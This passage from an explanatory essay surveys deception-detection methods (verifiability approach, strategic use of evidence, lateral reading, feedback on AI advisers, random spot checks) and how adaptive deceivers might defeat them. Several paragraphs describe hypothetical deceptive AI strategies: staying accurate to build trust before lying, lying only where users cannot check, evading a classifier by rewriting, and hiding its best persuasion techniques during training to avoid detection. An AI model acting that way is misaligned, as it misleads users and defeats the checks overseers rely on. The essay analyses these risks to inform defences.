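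Some distrust also spread beyond the manipulative adviser. After learning about the deception in the DISARM study, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. Belief that such assistants have their users' interests at heart fell by 0.43 points out of 7 among people who had seen warnings and by 0.06 among those who had not. In the LLMimic study, trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points out of 7 whether participants took the tutorial or watched the history video. A small fall may be an improvement, since AI does sometimes mislead people, but it is harmful when it leads someone to reject good medical advice.

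Warnings can also increase the pressure to comply. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more obliged to follow it. When warnings are repeated, people gradually stop noticing them.

False reassurance is harder to notice because it affects the messages that carry no warning. Someone who has learned five manipulation techniques may relax when none of them appears, and a user of tagged replies may treat an untagged one as safe. Smith and colleagues worry that their interface could encourage people to stay in a conversation they should leave, because the warnings make it feel supervised. In their experiment, a missing tag was informative because the tags reflected the adviser's own plan. They also piloted a text classifier, but its labels barely matched human judgement, so a user who trusted the replies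 it left untagged would have been choosing almost at random.

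## Which checks are harder for a deceiver to satisfy?

A check is harder for a deceiver to satisfy when the result depends on something outside the message, such as a bank's records or how the advice turns out. The deceiver has complete control over the message, but has to tamper with the outside evidence or hope that nobody looks at it.

### Details that somebody can check

People who lie about where they were sound suspicious if they are vague, but every detail they add gives an investigator something to look into. The psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher predicted that liars would get round this by offering details that nobody can check, such as a rabbit that startled them in the park. Their *verifiability approach* therefore counts only the details that can be checked. In an early test on 38 people, reported in their 2014 paper *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies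 by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, liars gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers but about as many uncheckable ones.

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) argued in *The verifiability approach* that publicising their test, which looks for details an investigator could verify, would help investigators, even though publicising a test usually helps deceivers. In their experiment, 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 innocent people wrote statements. The researchers told half of them beforehand that someone would check whether their details were verifiable. Truth tellers responded by giving more verifiable details and liars didn't, so the two became easier to tell apart. This makes sense because an honest person can add the name of the friend they had lunch with, while a liar who names a friend has to worry about what the friend will say. The experiment was small, with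 only about 22 people in each of its four groups.

In *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (2021), Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues repeated the warned half of the experiment with 72 people in Amsterdam, after publishing their analysis plan. Readers later judged the Dutch alibis from this study with the detailedness rule. The table shows the average number of details per statement.

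| Type of detail | Truth tellers | Liars | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38 |
| All details | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 |

In the replication, truth tellers again gave more verifiable details than liars, but the gap was less than half the original d of 1.14. Counting all details distinguished the two groups better than counting only verifiable ones, and Verschuere and colleagues found the same in the original data (d = 1.56 for all details, 1.14 for verifiable ones). On this evidence, an assessor who only reads statements gains nothing from separating verifiable details from the rest. Everyone in the replication had received the warning, so the study can't show whether the warning widens the gap.

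Pooled results are similar. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis of 28 samples, found a d of 0.49. The effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, but smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible, as deceivers outside the laboratory nearly always do. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, including Nahari and Vrij, 2021) put the effect at 0.42 and found that it depended on whether speakers had been warned. This is weaker evidence about the warning than a single randomized experiment would provide, because studies that used a warning may also have differed in other ways.

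The coders in the replication didn't check any of the details, so an invented lunch with a named friend scored as highly as a real one. Without such checks, the verifiability approach relies on another sign of truth that a language model can fake. The prospect of somebody ringing the friend is what deters a liar. Only 46% of participants in the replication thought the interviewer was likely to check their details. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that participants realise researchers can't obtain security footage or inspect phones. Most readers of an email or an article can't either, but the police often can.

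A deceiver who expects a check can use real details. In *Can someone fabricate verifiable details when planning in advance?* (2015), 102 people imagined stealing money from either an open café or a closed bank, and planned an alibi in advance. Both groups found this difficult, but the café alibis contained 30% more verifiable details. A thief at a café can buy a coffee, chat to the staff and keep the receipt, all of which an investigator can confirm. But the receipt would show only that the thief was in the café, which was not in dispute.

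The choice of which details to check therefore matters. Suppose a statement has ten checkable details and an investigator picks three at random. If four of the ten are false, the chance of finding at least one is 83%. If only one is false, the chance falls to 30%, so a single lie in a true story will usually go undetected. The investigator would do better to pick the detail on which the conclusion depends. Even this would fail with the pension article, which misleads by leaving out a report.

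### Facts that the interviewer holds back

An investigator who has some evidence can use it to test a suspect's honesty before revealing it. Psychologists at the University of Gothenburg developed this method, called the *Strategic Use of Evidence*. Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Interrogation*, illustrate it with a robbery near a liquor store, where a camera has recorded the suspect.

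If the interviewer starts by mentioning the recording of the suspect in the store, a guilty suspect can say he went in for milk. So the interviewer says nothing about it and asks him to describe his evening. A guilty suspect will often leave out the store. The interviewer then asks narrower questions, such as whether he was near the store at about seven and whether he went in at all. A guilty suspect who denies going in contradicts the recording without knowing it exists. An innocent suspect who bought milk there has no reason to deny going in.

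The interviewer reveals the evidence only after the suspect has finished his account, and does so in stages, from vague to precise. The interviewer might first say that somebody has information placing the suspect in the district, and later that a camera recorded him inside the store. A liar may change his story at each stage to fit what he has just heard, so that it contradicts itself as well as the evidence.

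In a Swedish experiment, police trainees who had learned the method judged 85.4% of mock suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained trainees. The trained group was about equally accurate with liars and truth tellers, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. A later American study also found a large improvement, 65% against 43%, but the trained officers still got about a third of their judgments wrong. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues repeat a suggestion that the American officers were harder to teach because many had years of experience and their own way of interviewing. Pär Anders Granhag and Maria Hartwig, who co-wrote the article, did much of the original research on the method.

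*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) supports the basic mechanism. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and they did so more when the interviewer disclosed it late or gradually rather than early. The review also found signs that small studies reported larger effects, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished, so the true effects may be smaller.

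Police forces teach the method widely, so guilty suspects may know about it. *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015) tested the effect of this knowledge by telling some mock suspects which tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Guilty suspects who knew the tactics said they were a little more forthcoming than those who didn't, but still less forthcoming than innocent suspects.

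The method may keep working after it becomes public, partly because the interviewer only has to keep the evidence secret. Cryptographers similarly design ciphers assuming that an enemy knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key. To pass, a suspect who has read about the interview method still has to guess everything the interviewer might know and tell a story that fits all of it. The safest such story stays close to the truth, which also makes it more useful to the police.

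The interviewer needs independent evidence, which should suggest guilt without proving it, since conclusive evidence would make the test unnecessary. The method stops working if the suspect finds out what the evidence is. Honest people also forget things and mix up the order of events, so a contradiction may be an ordinary memory failure. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues recommend always letting the suspect explain it.

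People can try something similar on a chatbot by asking it about a subject they already know well. But the model was probably trained on most of the public records that a user could hold back, and a deceptive model could answer these questions honestly and lie only on questions the user can't answer.

### Leaving the page

Readers usually can't question an article's writer, but they can find out what other people say about the source. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2019) compared how 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites. The historians and students tended to study the site itself, and were often misled by an official-looking logo or domain name. The fact-checkers glanced at an unfamiliar site, then opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind it, a method the paper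 calls *lateral reading*. They reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time.

One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both have professional-looking sites. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while most of the students chose the College and many of the historians thought both were reliable. People who examined only the College's site found few clues to its background, but a quick search turned up the split.

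The historians failed even though they evaluate sources for a living. Close reading works on an old letter whose author never expected historians to examine it, but a website's owner can design the site to convince visitors who look closely.

Many schools and libraries still teach close examination, often with a checklist such as the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy, purpose). Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2020), in *Educating for Misunderstanding*, argue that such lists direct students to features that any site can copy. Anyone can register a .org address, write a sober "About" page and add references. The researchers asked 263 college students with internet access to evaluate a site that described its research as nonpartisan. More than 90% never discovered that a public relations firm had created it. Many students relied on the features that checklists recommend.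 This fits the criticism, but the researchers didn't randomly assign students to learn a checklist, so it doesn't prove that checklists caused the failure.

Lateral reading can be taught. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022), a later trial in six American high schools, compared classes that took six 50-minute lessons with similar classes that didn't. Among the 499 students, those who took the lessons improved more at judging real websites. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so differences between teachers or schools could explain some of the result.

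To deceive a lateral reader, a deceiver has to influence pages that belong to other people. Well-known organisations can seldom do this, because too many critics and journalists have already written about them. It is easier when the organisation is new or the claim is obscure, and nobody independent has discussed it. The deceiver can then publish several supporting pages, which language models have made easy to write.

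Searching can make matters worse in such cases. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which searching online to evaluate a false news article made people more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Searching for the article's own headline tended to return such sources, since the sites most likely to repeat a false claim's wording are those that endorse it. A lateral reader does better to search for the organisation behind the article and then choose carefully among the results. With the pension article, searching for the fund's name and latest accounts could turn up the report that the writer omitted, whereas searching for the article's title might find only copies of it.

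### Finding out whether the advice was right

Someone who uses the same source repeatedly can judge it by its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this with an AI. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

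The table shows how many students switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation. The first three rows come from two experiments with 251 students in total, one with feedback and one without. The last two come from a third experiment, which randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not.

| Fifth question | AI's record in the first four | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
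|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student was unsure | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Student was unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student was right and confident | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student was right and confident | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong AI persuaded more students than the consistently right one (48% against 38%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Students in the first two experiments had read a warning that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically, but they evidently still didn't notice four wrong answers in a row.

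Feedback taught students to discount an AI that had always been wrong, but it made them more vulnerable to one that was right four times and then lied. In the last two rows, the AI always argued for a false answer, so the 67% are students who gave up a correct answer because an AI with a perfect record told them to. On average, students in the third experiment had been 95% confident in that correct answer. A strategic deceiver can pass this check by being accurate until a lie is worth telling, just as a con artist might promptly repay the first few small loans.

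Students also didn't learn from feedback why the AI was wrong. Those who had used the consistently wrong AI thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9). The reason matters because an adviser who makes honest mistakes will probably keep making them at about the same rate, while a deceptive one can choose when to be wrong.

Students were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the first conversation, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it if its answer was right and 57% if its answer was wrong. These conversations were about questions that students had answered confidently, so they may have known enough to spot a bad argument. The advantage of being right disappeared on questions they were unsure about, which are the ones people usually bring to an adviser.

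People rarely get prompt, clear feedback outside an experiment. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to notice errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. The outcome of a job application or a business decision depends on many things besides the advice, and some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

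Expert work often has all these problems. Somebody who commissions a review of 200 studies can't confirm its conclusion without reading many of the studies, which is the work they wanted to avoid. An investor can at least see whether an investment made money, but luck affects the result so much that it is weak evidence about the adviser. Suppose good advice succeeds 60% of the time and worthless advice 50%. Telling the two apart with reasonable reliability takes about 150 outcomes, so a client who makes ten such decisions a year would need 15 years.

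Random spot checks can replace some of the missing feedback. The client pays an expert to check a few answers thoroughly, without letting the adviser know which. If 1% of an AI's answers are deceptive, checking 100 random answers gives a 63% chance of finding at least one deception. If only 0.1% are deceptive, the chance is about 10%. Because a deceiver will save its lies for the answers that matter most, the client should check those far more often than the rest.

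### Lists that change or stay secret

Teachers could also keep using surface signs and replace them as deceivers adapt. One proposal from AI alignment research would largely automate this. Developers would train an AI to persuade people of both true and false statements. A second AI would search its arguments for techniques that people can understand and recognise, and calculate each technique's validity, which is how much more often it appears in arguments for false statements than in arguments for true ones. A detector would then learn to flag those techniques, and people would check a sample of its flags. Next, the persuader would train against people helped by the detector, and any new techniques it found would be added to the list of those to flag. Developers would repeat the process with each new generation of models, so that people could learn about a technique before a deceptive model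 used it on them.

This would measure warning signs in a deceiver that is already trying to avoid them, which most research on lying has not done. It might also encourage better arguments. If the detector learned that some kinds of argument are much easier to make for true statements, the persuader would have a reason to use them when telling the truth.

One objection is that the list could leak, and criminals or other AI systems could use it as a manual of techniques that work on people. Teaching the public to resist the techniques would also mean revealing them. Deceivers might even infer an unpublished list from the messages the detector flagged.

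A leaked list still has some value if avoiding the flagged techniques forces a deceiver to use less effective ones or give up. Whether it does depends on the technique. The e-book chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its promotion, but a list that flagged moral reframing would have pushed the persuaders in the political experiments towards facts, which worked better.

Secrecy has drawbacks too. Only software could use a secret list, and honest writers whose messages it flagged couldn't find out why or challenge the result. The software would also have to limit how often anyone could test a message, since the model that rewrote lies to get past a classifier did much better with repeated attempts.

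An updated list stays useful until deceivers adapt to it. If they need two months to adapt and the list changes once a year, it is out of date for ten months of every year. Fake videos with normal blinking appeared within weeks of the paper on blinking, while a new school lesson can take years to reach most pupils. Frequent updates are therefore practical for software but not for public education.

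The proposal also requires questions with known answers, because the developers must know which of the persuader's statements are false. Techniques that work on these questions may differ from those that work on questions whose answers nobody can establish. A model that intended to deceive people after its release would also have a reason to avoid using its best techniques in the training exercise, to keep them off the list.
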